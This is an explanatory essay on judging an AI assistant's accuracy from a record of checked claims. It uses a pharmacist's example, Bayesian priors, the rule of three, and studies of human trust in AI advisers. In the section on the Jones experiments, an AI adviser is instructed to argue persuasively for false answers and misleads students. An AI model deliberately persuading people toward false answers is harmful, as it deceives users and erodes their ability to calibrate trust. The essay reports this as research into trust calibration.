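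The correction removes the bias but does not recover the lost information. Even if she knew *f* exactly, twenty lenient checks in this example would give an estimate of the assistant's accuracy only about as precise as one from eleven proper checks. This matters most when the assistant passes every check, because the formula leaves a perfect score unchanged, at (1 − 0.40)/(1 − 0.40) = 1, even though the record is much weaker evidence than it looks. An assistant that is right 85 per cent of the time has about a 4 per cent chance of getting twenty passes from a careful checker, and about a 15 per cent chance from the lenient one.

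### Experts with the right answer in front of them

Even a qualified reader with a good source can let an error stand. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. A checklist showed which of the five parts of the answer were correct, so the teachers could work out the fair mark. The fair mark was 8 for half of the teachers and 2 for the other half. The researchers also randomly attributed the proposed mark to either a human colleague or an AI system.

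When the proposed mark was too harsh, teachers' own marks were about 1.4 points from the fair one if they thought a colleague had proposed it, and about 1.6 points if they thought an AI had. After adjusting for the teachers' characteristics, the AI label made the gap 22 per cent larger. When the proposed mark was too generous, the label made no measurable difference, and the average gap was between 1.8 and 1.9 points. The proposed mark was three points off, so on average the teachers left much of the error in place, whoever they thought had made it.

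The paper attributes most of the AI label's effect to teachers thinking that the harsh AI was competent. This is hard to reconcile with its report that teachers rated human graders as more able, whether the grading was harsh or generous. Teachers also gave these ratings after marking, so their marks may have influenced the ratings. The task was hypothetical and covered only one exercise per teacher. Real checking is usually harder because nobody supplies a checklist.

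For the pharmacist, the size of the errors that remained matters more than the label. Reading the assistant's dose first may bias her reading of the reference towards that dose. She could look up the dose and write it down before she looks at the assistant's answer again. The experiment didn't test this, but she would at least reach a verdict without the assistant's figure in front of her.

### What people learn from an adviser's mistakes

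Jones and colleagues tested whether people adjust to an adviser's record, both when they find out the correct answers and when they don't. In Experiment 1, 123 students answered 30 questions with two options each, mostly on physics, probability and logic. For example, they had to say on which day a sourdough starter that doubles daily reaches half its day-10 size. The students got 49 per cent right, about what they would have got by guessing. Each student then discussed five questions with an adviser, GPT-4.5, which the researchers had instructed to argue for the answer they assigned. On the first four questions, the adviser was always right, right half the time or always wrong, depending on the student's group, and the students saw the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth, the adviser always disagreed with the student.

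The team repeated this in Experiment 2 with 128 students who never saw the correct answers. In Experiment 3, they randomly assigned 420 students to see the answers or not. This time the fifth question was the one each student had most confidently got right, so the adviser was always wrong about it. In Experiment 4, they recruited adults online and compared GPT-5 with human advisers. The table shows how many people who talked with an adviser chose its answer to the fifth question.

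| Experiment | Saw correct answers? | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4, AI adviser | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, human adviser | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

When people saw the correct answers, they followed an AI adviser with a good record more than one with a bad record. When they didn't, the record made no measurable difference, although Experiment 3 showed a gap between 38 and 48 per cent that could easily be chance. On the first question of Experiment 4, before the AI had any record, 83 per cent of the people it disagreed with adopted its answer. The team concludes that people start with high trust in AI advisers and mostly lose it when they see errors.

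A good record can also make a later error more persuasive. In Experiment 1, an adviser that had been right four times out of four argued for a false answer to 24 students, and 96 per cent of them accepted it. This was understandable, since they were unsure of the answer and the adviser had not yet let them down. In Experiment 3, though, 67 per cent of those who had seen a clean record gave up a correct answer they had been nearly certain of, compared with 38 per cent of those who had met the same adviser without seeing the correct answers. Checking protected people from the bad adviser but seems to have made them more likely to accept the good adviser's mistake. The pharmacist could face the same risk after twenty successes.

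The percentages themselves probably don't apply to ordinary use. Participants had only five short conversations and weren't paid for being right, and the team chose questions that people find hard. The models argued for an assigned answer as persuasively as they could, whereas an ordinary assistant's errors are usually accidental. Experiments 1 to 3 used students at one university, and Experiment 4 had no comparison group that went without the correct answers.

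The comparison with human advisers has a similar limit. Across all the conversations in Experiment 4, the AI persuaded people 83 per cent of the time and the humans 65 per cent, and only the AI gained measurably from a good record. But the human advisers were other participants with no special knowledge, and about half the time they had to argue against their own original answer. One said that the helium in a balloon "makes it defy gravity". Even when their assigned answer was true, the humans made false statements 35 per cent of the time, compared with about 5 per cent for the AI. Poor explanations may have kept them from gaining trust when they were right, and a competent colleague might not have that problem.

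Participants were also unable to tell error from deception. In Experiment 1, students whose adviser was always wrong rated the likelihood that it had made mistakes at 5.7 out of 7 on average, and the likelihood that it had instructions to mislead them at 5.9. The researchers had instructed it to mislead. Whether a wrong claim is an error or a deception affects what it implies about other claims. A mistake about a rare drug suggests a gap in what the assistant has learned, and its claims about common drugs may be unaffected. An assistant with instructions to mislead could be wrong about anything, including subjects it had previously got right.

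People without feedback did notice some of the errors. In the first four conversations of Experiment 2, when the adviser disagreed with them, students adopted its answer 83 per cent of the time if it was always right and 53 per cent of the time if it was always wrong. Afterwards they also rated the always-wrong adviser as mistaken more often. Yet by the fifth question they followed both advisers about equally. They had resisted particular claims without becoming more sceptical of the adviser, perhaps because nobody had confirmed that they were right to resist. The pharmacist can get that confirmation from her reference books. If she writes down each verdict as she reaches it, she won't have to rely on her impression of the assistant's accuracy.

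## Estimating accuracy from the checks

The pharmacist has checked twenty of the assistant's claims about medicines, and all of them were right. An assistant that is right 95 per cent of the time would have about a one in three chance of passing all twenty checks, so she shouldn't conclude that this one never errs. To estimate its accuracy, she has to consider every level of accuracy that could have produced this record, and how plausible each one was before she started. The calculations below assume that she chose the claims at random and checked them properly.

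### Adding the checks to the prior

Suppose at first that she considers only three possibilities, all equally likely: the assistant is right 99, 90 or 70 per cent of the time. The chance of twenty right out of twenty is 82 per cent in the first case, 12 per cent in the second and less than 0.1 per cent in the third. Using Bayes' rule, she multiplies the prior probability of each case by the chance of her result in that case, then rescales the products so that they add up to 100 per cent. This gives 87 per cent for the first case, 13 per cent for the second and almost nothing for the third. Her checks have practically ruled out an assistant that is right 70 per cent of the time, but not one that is right 90 per cent.

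Accuracy could really be any figure from 0 to 100 per cent, so her prior has to be a curve that gives some weight to each. A convenient choice is the *Beta distribution*, in which the weight on an accuracy of *θ* is proportional to

θᵃ⁻¹ (1 − θ)ᵇ⁻¹

where she chooses *a* and *b* to fit her beliefs. If the accuracy is *θ*, the chance of getting *r* right claims and *w* wrong ones, in a given order, is θʳ(1 − θ)ʷ. Multiplying the two expressions gives

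θᵃ⁺ʳ⁻¹ (1 − θ)ᵇ⁺ʷ⁻¹

This is another Beta distribution, with *a* + *r* in place of *a* and *b* + *w* in place of *b*. She can therefore treat her prior as if she had already seen *a* right claims and *b* wrong ones, and simply add the new counts. Her estimate of the accuracy, which is also the chance that the next claim is right, is the mean of the distribution:

(*a* + *r*)/(*a* + *b* + *r* + *w*)

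If *a* and *b* are both 1, the prior is flat, so every level of accuracy is equally likely at the start. After twenty correct claims, the counts are 21 and 1, and the mean is 21/22, or 95.5 per cent. The probability that the accuracy is below *x* is then *x* to the power of 21. This is 5 per cent when *x* is 86.7 per cent, so she can be 95 per cent sure that the accuracy is higher than 86.7 per cent.

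She can also work out the chance that the next ten claims are all correct. Each correct claim adds one to her count, so the chance is 21/22 × 22/23 × … × 30/31. Everything cancels except 21/31, which is about 68 per cent, so even after a perfect record there is nearly a one in three chance that at least one of the ten is wrong.

### Starting from what she already knows

A flat prior puts half its weight on accuracies below 50 per cent, though few people would believe a current assistant is that inaccurate. Statisticians disagree about which prior is neutral, and Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, show that the choice makes a large difference when a record contains no failures. If the pharmacist set *a* and *b* to 0.5, another common choice, her estimate after twenty right claims would be 97.6 per cent. If she set both to zero,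 it would be 100 per cent. Winkler and his co-authors recommend a prior that reflects what people know.

Suppose that published tests and her colleagues' experience lead her to expect an accuracy of 85 per cent, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 10 percentage points. For a mean of *m* and a standard deviation of *d*, the prior is worth

*a* + *b* = *m*(1 − *m*)/*d*² − 1

observations. Here that is 0.85 × 0.15/0.01 − 1 = 11.75, of which 85 per cent, or 9.99, count as right and the other 1.76 as wrong. The table compares her estimates from the two priors.

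| Checks so far | Estimate from flat prior | Estimate from informed prior |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 85% |
| 5 right | 85.7% | 89.5% |
| 20 right | 95.5% | 94.4% |
| 20 right, 1 wrong | 91.3% | 91.6% |
| 100 right | 99.0% | 98.4% |

The estimates from the two priors differ by about four percentage points after five checks, but by only one after twenty. The informed prior's estimate starts much higher but is the lower of the two after twenty checks, because that prior includes the equivalent of 1.76 wrong claims, while the flat prior includes the equivalent of one.

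A single error has a large effect on a short record. If the twenty-first claim turns out to be wrong, the estimate from the flat prior falls from 95.5 to 91.3 per cent, so the estimated error rate nearly doubles. The accuracy she can be 95 per cent sure the assistant exceeds falls from 86.7 to 80.2 per cent. She would need another 21 right claims, with no errors, to bring her estimate back to 95.5 per cent. One error is no reason to abandon the assistant, since even one that is right 95 per cent of the time makes at least one error in most runs of 21 claims.

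### The rule of three

If *n* checks have found no errors, the *rule of three* puts the highest plausible error rate at 3/*n*, with 95 per cent confidence. When the error rate is *e*, the chance of *n* clean checks is (1 − *e*) to the power of *n*. This falls to 5 per cent when *e* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Hanley and Lippman-Hand gave the rule in a 1983 article, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*, which discussed how much a doctor can conclude from a series of patients in which nothing has gone wrong.

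For twenty checks the rule gives 15 per cent, a little above the exact figure of 13.9. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons of the rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, when some were claiming to have had no complications at all. They give it for series of more than thirty cases. The table uses the exact calculation to show how many clean checks the pharmacist would need to be confident that the error rate is below various limits.

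| Error rate below | Clean checks needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

At two minutes each, 299 checks would take her about ten hours. If she found one error, she would need 473 checks in total, with no further errors, to support the same limit. She can therefore show by checking that an assistant is fairly good, but hardly that it is safe enough for claims where one error in a thousand would be too many.

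The limit from the rule of three is pessimistic, and using it as an estimate can lead to bad decisions. Winkler and Smith became interested in the problem when Smith's newborn daughter tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder. The screening programme had tested about 13,000 babies without a false alarm. A pessimistic false-alarm rate would have led the doctors to underestimate the chance that she had the disorder. If they had used the rule of three's limit, 3/13,000, they would have put that chance at 1.8 per cent. Winkler and colleagues used an informed prior and the mean of the resulting distribution, and put it at 5.3 per cent, almost three times as high.

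The pharmacist should likewise use the mean, 95.5 per cent, to estimate the chance that the next claim is right. Suppose the assistant contradicts an old leaflet about a dose. If she uses the lower figure, 86.7 per cent, to be careful, she gives the leaflet too much credit, and the leaflet's dose may be the dangerous one. The lower figure is more useful for deciding whether she has done enough checks.

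### Claims from the same answer

These calculations treat the twenty claims as separate pieces of evidence, but claims from the same answer are often right or wrong together. If the assistant confuses hydralazine, a drug for high blood pressure, with hydroxyzine, an antihistamine, it may get five claims wrong in one answer. An assistant that searches the web may also take a whole answer from one page.

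Survey statisticians adjust for this with an *effective sample size*, the number of independent checks that would be as informative as the ones somebody actually made. If *n* claims come in answers of *k* claims each, it is

*n*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *ρ* is the correlation between claims in the same answer. It is 0 if an error in one claim does not change the chance of an error in another, and 1 if all the claims in an answer are right or wrong together. Suppose the pharmacist's twenty claims came from four answers with five claims each. If the correlation is 0.5, they provide as much information as 20/(1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 6.7, independent claims. The next table combines this effective number with a flat prior, which is an approximation but shows the size of the effect.

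| Correlation within answers | Effective number of claims | Estimated accuracy | 95% sure it is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 95.5% | 86.7% |
| 0.1 | 14.3 | 93.9% | 82.2% |
| 0.5 | 6.7 | 88.5% | 67.7% |
| 1 | 4 | 83.3% | 54.9% |

She can't tell from a perfect record which row applies to her, because she has no errors to check for clustering. She can more easily avoid the problem by drawing the twenty claims at random from a month's list, since few of them will then come from the same answer. But if she has checked four answers in full, she should treat her record as fewer than twenty independent observations, perhaps as few as four.

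### When the assistant changes

A record also loses value when the assistant changes. The company may replace the model or give it a new search tool, or the pharmacist may switch on a setting that makes it spend longer on each answer. Her old checks still provide some evidence, since the new version is probably similar in many ways, but they deserve less weight than checks on the new version.

A simple way to do this is to multiply the old counts by a number between 0 and 1 before adding them to the prior. If she halves the weight of her twenty right claims, they count as ten. From a flat prior, the estimate is then 11/12, or 91.7 per cent, and she can be 95 per cent sure only that the accuracy is above 76.2 per cent. If she then checks ten claims from the new version and finds nine right, her estimate becomes 20/22, or 90.9 per cent. It would have been 93.8 per cent if she had given the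 old checks full weight, and 83.3 per cent if she had ignored them.

The weight of one half is a judgement she can't derive from the record. A weight near 1 might be justified if only the assistant's tone has changed, and a weight near 0 if the model is completely new. Discounting only makes her less certain and moves her estimate back towards her prior, so if she has good reason to think the new version is better, she should raise the prior too.

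There is little independent evidence on how accuracy changes from one version to the next. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that the models behind ChatGPT had become significantly better at health questions than the one in the study, which the company had since phased out. The spokesperson cited internal data showing that many new models were far less likely to make common types of mistakes. The claim is plausible, but it comes from the company that sells the models and covers health questions in general. If the improvements are mostly on well-documented facts, as the survey of rare knowledge found, accuracy on rare medicines may have changed little even if the average rose.

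A record can go out of date even when the model stays the same, because the questions can change. In the study described in the same article, about half of the mistakes appeared to come from users leaving out important symptoms or giving too little information. If the pharmacist's record comes from carefully worded questions, it may overstate how accurate the assistant will be when she types a hurried one between customers. She should therefore record the question, date, model and settings beside each verdict.

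### How people respond to a record

People learn from an adviser's record when somebody shows them the correct answers, but their trust matches that record only roughly. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, students who disagreed with an always-right adviser adopted its answer 80 per cent of the time in the first conversation and 95 per cent of the time in the fourth. The figure fell from 77 to 54 per cent with an adviser that was right half the time, and from 56 to 35 per cent with one that was always wrong. The advisers had no record in the first conversation, so the initial differences must have come from chance or from their arguments. The changes between the first and fourth conversations are better evidence of learning, though the groups were small and the always-right adviser had little room to gain.

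On the fifth question, 61 per cent of students still followed the adviser that had been wrong all four times. By then, someone who started with a flat prior would estimate its accuracy at one in six, and would do best to choose the other answer if the question had two options. Someone who started with the pharmacist's informed prior would still estimate its accuracy at 63 per cent, so it would make sense for them to follow it on a question they were unsure about. But under that prior, the chance of four errors in a row was only about 3 in 1,000, so a careful person would also start to doubt the prior. Some of these students may have had sensible reasons to expect a good adviser and been too slow to give up that expectation.

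The students' ratings also suggest low resolution. On a seven-point scale, those with the always-right adviser rated their willingness to follow its advice in a real situation at 4.1, and those with the half-right adviser at 3.9. They had noticed the difference in accuracy, since they scored the half-right adviser much higher for how often it was wrong (4.6 against 3.0), but they gave the difference little weight when considering whether to take the advice.

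The order of right and wrong claims can also affect trust. The Beta calculation uses only the totals, so it gives the same estimate whether an error comes before or after twenty right claims, but people may judge the two records differently. Nourani and colleagues (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, report that their earlier work found some evidence that good and bad first impressions affect both how much people rely on a system and how they think it works. Order should matter when the assistant may have changed, but then the latest checks deserve more weight, whereas a first impression gives more weight to the earliest. If the pharmacist works from her written totals, a mistake on her first day with the assistant will count the same as a later one.

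### Losing trust after a visible error

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), the best-known research on how people react to a machine's mistakes, is older than today's assistants. It reports five studies in which people could bet on either a person's forecasts or a statistical model's. In the first, 361 participants used application data to predict how well business students had done. Some saw the model's forecasts for fifteen students and the actual results, some made their own forecasts and saw the results, some did both and some did neither. They then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine a cash bonus.

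The model was more accurate than people in every study, but people who had seen it perform were less likely to bet on it. In the first study, average confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen no forecasts, and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. People made larger errors than the model, but seeing those errors hardly changed their confidence in their own forecasts. Across the five studies, 83 per cent of those who saw both the model's forecasts and the human ones saw the model do better, yet as a group they were among the least likely to choose it.

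Losing some confidence was reasonable. A person who expects a nearly perfect model and then sees it make an error should lower her estimate of its accuracy, as the pharmacist does. The mistake was switching to a forecaster with a worse record. The pharmacist would make the same mistake if she caught the assistant in one error and went back to relying on her memory for facts about rare drugs, without considering how often her memory is wrong.

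The evidence since then is mixed. Dietvorst and colleagues had found weaker results in some similar studies, so they repeated one of the five with 1,036 people, and the effect held up. The same researchers found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts slightly. Other researchers have reported the opposite, that people prefer an algorithm's judgement to a person's, and call this algorithm appreciation.

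Trust in a generative AI tool seems to decline gradually as people see more errors. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams, of which one, three or five were wrong. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool and win 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. The rules made it best for them to bid what the chance was worth to them. Average bids were 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five.

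These bids changed much less than the tool's record did. Someone with a flat prior who cared only about the average payoff, and expected the new tasks to be like the old ones, would have bid about 42, 33 and 25 cents. That is a range of 17 cents, while the actual bids had a range of six. Some participants may have disliked risk or doubted their own ability to write a good prompt, which would lower the bids and might narrow the range. But weak adjustment also fits other evidence that people update their trust across domains at about half the rate that Bayes' rule recommends. Since everybody saw at least one error, the experiment can't show whether the first error lowers trust more than later ones, as algorithm aversion would suggest.

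The team had expected errors on easy diagrams to put people off more than errors on hard ones, because they are more surprising. The average bids were 23 and 25 cents, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The pharmacist has more reason to care which kind of claim is wrong. If 70 per cent of her questions concern common facts, an error on a common fact is relevant to most of her questions, while an error on a rare drug is mainly relevant to the rest.

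People can also trust an AI less without avoiding it. In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, an adviser's record mattered more when the adviser was an AI than when it was a person, as Dietvorst's team would have predicted, but the AI was still more persuasive overall. In *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026) reviewed six studies and concluded that people's reliance on an AI does not always fall as far as their reported trust. Only one of the six deliberately exposed people to AI errors, so there is very little evidence for this conclusion, but it suggests that a user who says she has stopped trusting an assistant may still be acting on its answers.

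### Users who rely on AI by habit

A long run of good experiences may make a user less attentive to the next answer. Ahmed, Leroy and colleagues (2026) call habitual reliance on AI *learned dependency*. In *Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption*, they tested whether people who report more of it are worse at telling good health information from bad.

In the first experiment, 338 students, nearly all in business or economics, read a hospital's discharge instructions next to a version written by GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The researchers randomly gave each student either a faithful version or one with medical details changed in three places, and put key passages in bold for some students. The students, who had already answered six questions about how much they depended on AI, then rated how much they trusted the AI's version. The second experiment repeated this with 563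 online workers, changes in six places and a longer dependency questionnaire.

In both experiments, people trusted the correct version more than the incorrect one, but the gap was smaller among those who reported more dependency. In the second experiment, people with average dependency rated the correct version about 0.20 points higher on a five-point scale. Using a statistical model, the team estimated a gap of about 0.43 points for someone half a point below average in dependency and no gap for someone half a point above. More dependent people trusted both versions more, but the increase was over twice as large for the incorrect one. Bold type made no measurable difference, although in the second experiment it marked all six errors in the incorrect version. The original instructions were also on the screen, so anyone could have found the errors by comparing the two texts.

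The experiments don't show that dependency caused the poorer judgement, because the researchers randomized only the accuracy of the text and the bold type. People who read less carefully may both depend more on AI and miss more errors. In the first experiment, the answers on trust and dependency were so closely related that the two questionnaires may partly have measured the same thing. The second experiment had better questionnaires, but two of its four questions on trust were about AI tools in general rather than the text in front of the participant. Each person saw only one text, so Ahmed and colleagues could not observe anyone becoming dependent.

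MIT News describes an MIT Media Lab study in which people who relied on AI to verify facts became worse, over a month, at spotting misinformation without chatbots. If relying on the assistant similarly weakened the pharmacist's ability to notice errors from memory, she would catch fewer of them, even if she trusted it no more than before. The assistant's record would then appear to improve even if its accuracy hadn't changed.

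## How far accuracy in one domain supports claims in another

If the pharmacist starts from the informed prior, twenty right claims raise her estimate of the assistant's accuracy on medicines from 85 to 94.4 per cent. None of the twenty concerned her deposit. If they make her trust the deposit answer more, she is relying on an argument like this:

1. The assistant was right about medicines.
2. The same assistant is answering about her tenancy.
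3. Whatever made it right about medicines also operates when it answers about tenancies.
4. So it is probably right about her tenancy.

Her checks give her good evidence that the assistant was right about medicines. She can usually assume the same assistant is answering her questions about tenancies, though one product may use several models. For example, the results page of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a test of factual knowledge, lists Claude Fable 5 with a second model, Opus 4.8, as its fallback. Her assumption that the same causes make the assistant accurate in both domains is untested and doubtful. It can also be partly true, because an assistant needs several things to get a claim right, and medicines and tenancies share only some of them.

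### What medicines and tenancies have in common

To answer a question about a drug dose or a tenancy deposit, an assistant has to understand the question, and may have to apply a rule with exceptions or do arithmetic. An assistant that overlooks the word "unless" in a dosing guideline could easily overlook it in a lease. Her twenty checks are therefore some evidence that the assistant reads and reasons well enough to answer questions about tenancies, but much weaker evidence that it has the facts.

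Web search can help in both domains if she has it switched on both times. But national bodies publish and revise dose limits, while the rule on her deposit may be on a local website that nobody has updated for years.

A habit of admitting ignorance would also protect her in both domains. If the assistant tells her when it doesn't know something, it will give her few false claims about her tenancy even if it knows little tenancy law. She can't tell from her record whether it has this habit, because all twenty claims were right and she hasn't seen what it does when it doesn't know. If it had also declined to answer a few questions about rare drugs, she would have some evidence that it does.

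Local rules can make a large difference to accuracy even within healthcare. *AusClinBench* (2026) tested 28 models on Australian clinical policy. Together, the models correctly answered 87.6 per cent of questions about immunisation and screening, but only 56.0 per cent of questions about when a doctor needs approval to prescribe a subsidised medicine. The most accurate model scored 79.2 per cent on the approval questions and between 92.3 and 100 per cent in each of the other four domains. A pharmacist who had checked only that model's claims about immunisation would have overestimated its accuracy on subsidies, which she might well have considered part of the same subject. There were only 24 approval questions, so three more correct answers would have raised this model's score to about 92 per cent, but the models as a group also did poorly on them.

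Accuracy in law can also depend on the country. *DLawBench* (2026) scored models on legal consultations, and all six models in its breakdown by subject did worse on American criminal law than on Chinese criminal law. GPT-5.5 scored 0.59 for settling the facts and legal issues in the Chinese cases and 0.32 in the American ones. The American cases may have been harder, but either way, a user who expected a model to do as well on American criminal law as it had on Chinese criminal law would have been disappointed.

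### The reference class problem

The pharmacist also has to decide which group of claims her record applies to. The twenty claims she checked were all about medicines, but they were also all answers to factual questions, and all came from this assistant. Suppose that before any checks she expected it to be right on 75 per cent of claims about tenancies. The table shows what she would forecast for two tenancy claims if she applied her record to every claim in a given group and to none outside it.

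| Group she files the record under | Forecast for "The landlord has 14 days to reply" | Forecast for "This deduction is reasonable" |
|---|---|---|
| Medicines | 75% | 75% |
| Factual questions | 94.4% | 75% |
| This assistant | 94.4% | 94.4% |

The same twenty checks lead to forecasts almost twenty points apart, depending on which group of claims she uses, and she can't tell from the checks which group is right. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. The usual advice is to choose the narrowest group that contains enough cases. "Claims about rental deposits in my city" would be an excellent group, but she hasn't checked any. She has checked twenty claims in the broader group, "claims by this assistant", but all of them are unlike the one she wants to judge.

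Two groups of questions can also differ in difficulty. Huang points out in *Track Records* that a top scientist who takes on only extremely hard questions may have a poor record despite her ability. The pharmacist's record could mislead her in the opposite direction if her questions about medicines were easier than her questions about the deposit.

### What a human expert's record supports

People had to judge experts by their records long before AI assistants existed. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a layperson could choose between two experts who disagree. He considered their arguments, the opinions of other experts, their credentials, their biases and their track records, and thought that track records might be the best evidence. But a layperson can't tell whether an expert's past answers were right.

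Goldman replied that laypeople may be unable to check a claim at one time but able to check it later. Few people today can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will see for themselves. Someone who can't repair an air conditioner can tell whether it works after the repair. The pharmacist could build a small record of the assistant's accuracy on tenancies this way. If the assistant says that the office handling deposit disputes will ask for a signed inventory, she will find out whether that's right when she applies.

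A record like this establishes expertise within its own domain. Goldman defines an expert in a domain as someone with a large stock of true beliefs about it and the skills to apply them to new questions. He extends trust beyond the record when there is a reason to. For example, he extends it to people whom a proven expert has trained, because they probably have comparable information and methods. By that standard, the pharmacist can extend some of her trust in the assistant's answers about medicines to its answers about tenancies, because it uses much the same methods for both. But questions about tenancies require different information, and her checks didn't test whether the assistant has it.

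Learning takes time, so people become good at one subject partly by neglecting others. The pharmacist who spent years studying medicines had less time to study property law. Some abilities may still carry over. Slate Star Codex's *The General Factor Of Correctness* (2015) half-jokingly suggested choosing economists by whether they had accepted the then-unpopular view that people reached the Americas before the Clovis culture. The idea was that someone who can find the truth in a confused debate about prehistory should be able to do so in economics too. This argument relies on reasoning ability, so it gives little reassurance about facts a person has never looked up.

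Developers train a language model on text about many subjects, so it can correctly answer more questions about both medicines and tenancies than almost anyone. But it can also have gaps where a person wouldn't. People usually learn the basics first, so a client can expect a solicitor who explains an obscure exception correctly to know the ordinary rule. In *AdversaRiskQA* (2026), a test of factual accuracy in health, finance and law, models were more accurate on average on the advanced law questions than on the basic ones. A user therefore can't assume that an assistant has an ordinary rule right because it got a difficult one right.

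### A model with two domains

She can avoid choosing a single reference class by treating the assistant's accuracy on medicines and its accuracy on tenancies as two related unknowns. She needs an expected accuracy for each (85 per cent for medicines and 75 per cent for tenancies), a standard deviation for each (10 percentage points for both), and *r*, the correlation between her uncertainties about the two. If she learned the assistant's exact accuracy on medicines, she would learn nothing about its accuracy on tenancies if *r* were 0, and would know it exactly if *r* were 1.

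Her twenty right claims have already raised her estimate for medicines by 9.4 points, from 85 to 94.4 per cent.

Next she works out how much of this rise to pass on. A correlation of *r* means that if accuracy on medicines turns out to be one standard deviation above what she expected, she should expect accuracy on tenancies to be *r* standard deviations above its own starting point. This assumes that a straight line describes the relationship, which is only roughly true of percentages. Her checks affect her view of tenancies only through her view of medicines, so she can use the change in one estimate to calculate the change in the other:

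new tenancy estimate = old tenancy estimate + *r* × (tenancy spread/medicines spread) × (new medicines estimate − old medicines estimate)

With an *r* of 0.5, this gives 75 + 0.5 × (10/10) × 9.4, or 79.7 per cent. The checks also make her somewhat more certain about tenancies. They reduce her standard deviation for medicines from 10 to 4.0 points, which makes her standard deviation for tenancies the square root of 10² × (1 − *r*²) + 4.0² × *r*².

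| *r* | Medicines estimate | Tenancy estimate | Standard deviation for tenancies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.4% | 75.0% | 10.0 points |
| 0.5 | 94.4% | 79.7% | 8.9 points |
| 1 | 94.4% | 84.4% | 4.0 points |

Even when *r* is 1, her estimate for tenancies doesn't reach 94.4 per cent, because the checks raise it from its own starting point rather than setting it to the same level. If she applies her record to the assistant as a whole and expects 94.4 per cent on everything, she assumes the two accuracies are equal, which is a stronger assumption than perfect correlation.

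If six of her twenty checks had found errors, the same model would have lowered her estimate for medicines to 75.6 per cent and, with an *r* of 0.5, her estimate for tenancies to 70.3 per cent. Crichton's newspaper reader should likewise trust the foreign news less after reading the bad physics article.

More checks on medicines would add little. Even if she knew that the assistant was never wrong about medicines, her estimate for tenancies would be only 82.5 per cent with an *r* of 0.5. Checking tenancy claims directly is far more efficient. By the same formula as for medicines, her prior for tenancies is equivalent to 17.75 observations, of which 13.31 are right, so finding four tenancy claims right would raise her estimate to 17.31/21.75, or 79.6 per cent. Twenty checks on medicines give almost exactly the same estimate when *r* is 0.5.

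*r* describes her own uncertainty, so she can't look it up in the assistant's documentation. To estimate it, she can divide that uncertainty into a part about the assistant in general and a part specific to each domain. When her standard deviations for the two domains are equal, *r* is the general part's share of the variance. If the general part has a standard deviation of 5 points and the total is 10, *r* is 5²/10², or 0.25, and her estimate for tenancies rises to 77.4 per cent. If the general part's standard deviation is about 7 points, *r* is about 0.5.

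### AA-Omniscience

Tests that compare the same models across several fields give her some evidence about *r*. AA-Omniscience has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe how an AI agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources. Each has a short, exact answer, such as a date or a name. The models had no web search, and their instructions said that it was better to admit ignorance than to give a wrong answer. The main score is

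index = 100 × (right answers − wrong answers)/all questions

A model that is right on half the questions and wrong on the other half scores 0, as does one that declines them all.

When the company Artificial Analysis launched its AA-Omniscience test in November 2025, no model was best at everything. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest overall index, 4.8, and led in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Someone who chose an assistant for its record on health would have picked Grok 4, which wasn't the best model for law. The launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), reported that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one.

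Scores have risen sharply since then. On 5 September 2026, Artificial Analysis listed GPT-6 Astra with the highest index, 44, and Claude Fable 5.1 with the highest accuracy, 67 per cent. Fable 5.1 had an index of 43, so it must have answered about 24 per cent of the questions wrongly and either declined the rest or got them partly right.

The pharmacist shouldn't expect the assistant to be wrong that often in everyday use. Jackson and colleagues wanted questions that only an expert could answer, and they tried each one on models from many companies to make sure the final set was hard. Most of the pharmacist's questions are easier, and she can use web search.

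The test also can't show how much a single model's accuracy varies between domains. If the law questions are harder than the health questions, every model will look worse at law. The published chart therefore colours each model's score relative to the other models in the same domain. It shows that Grok 4 was the best at health, but not whether it knew more about health than about law. *AusClinBench* does compare one model's accuracy across domains, but the difficulty of the questions may explain some of the differences between domains there too.

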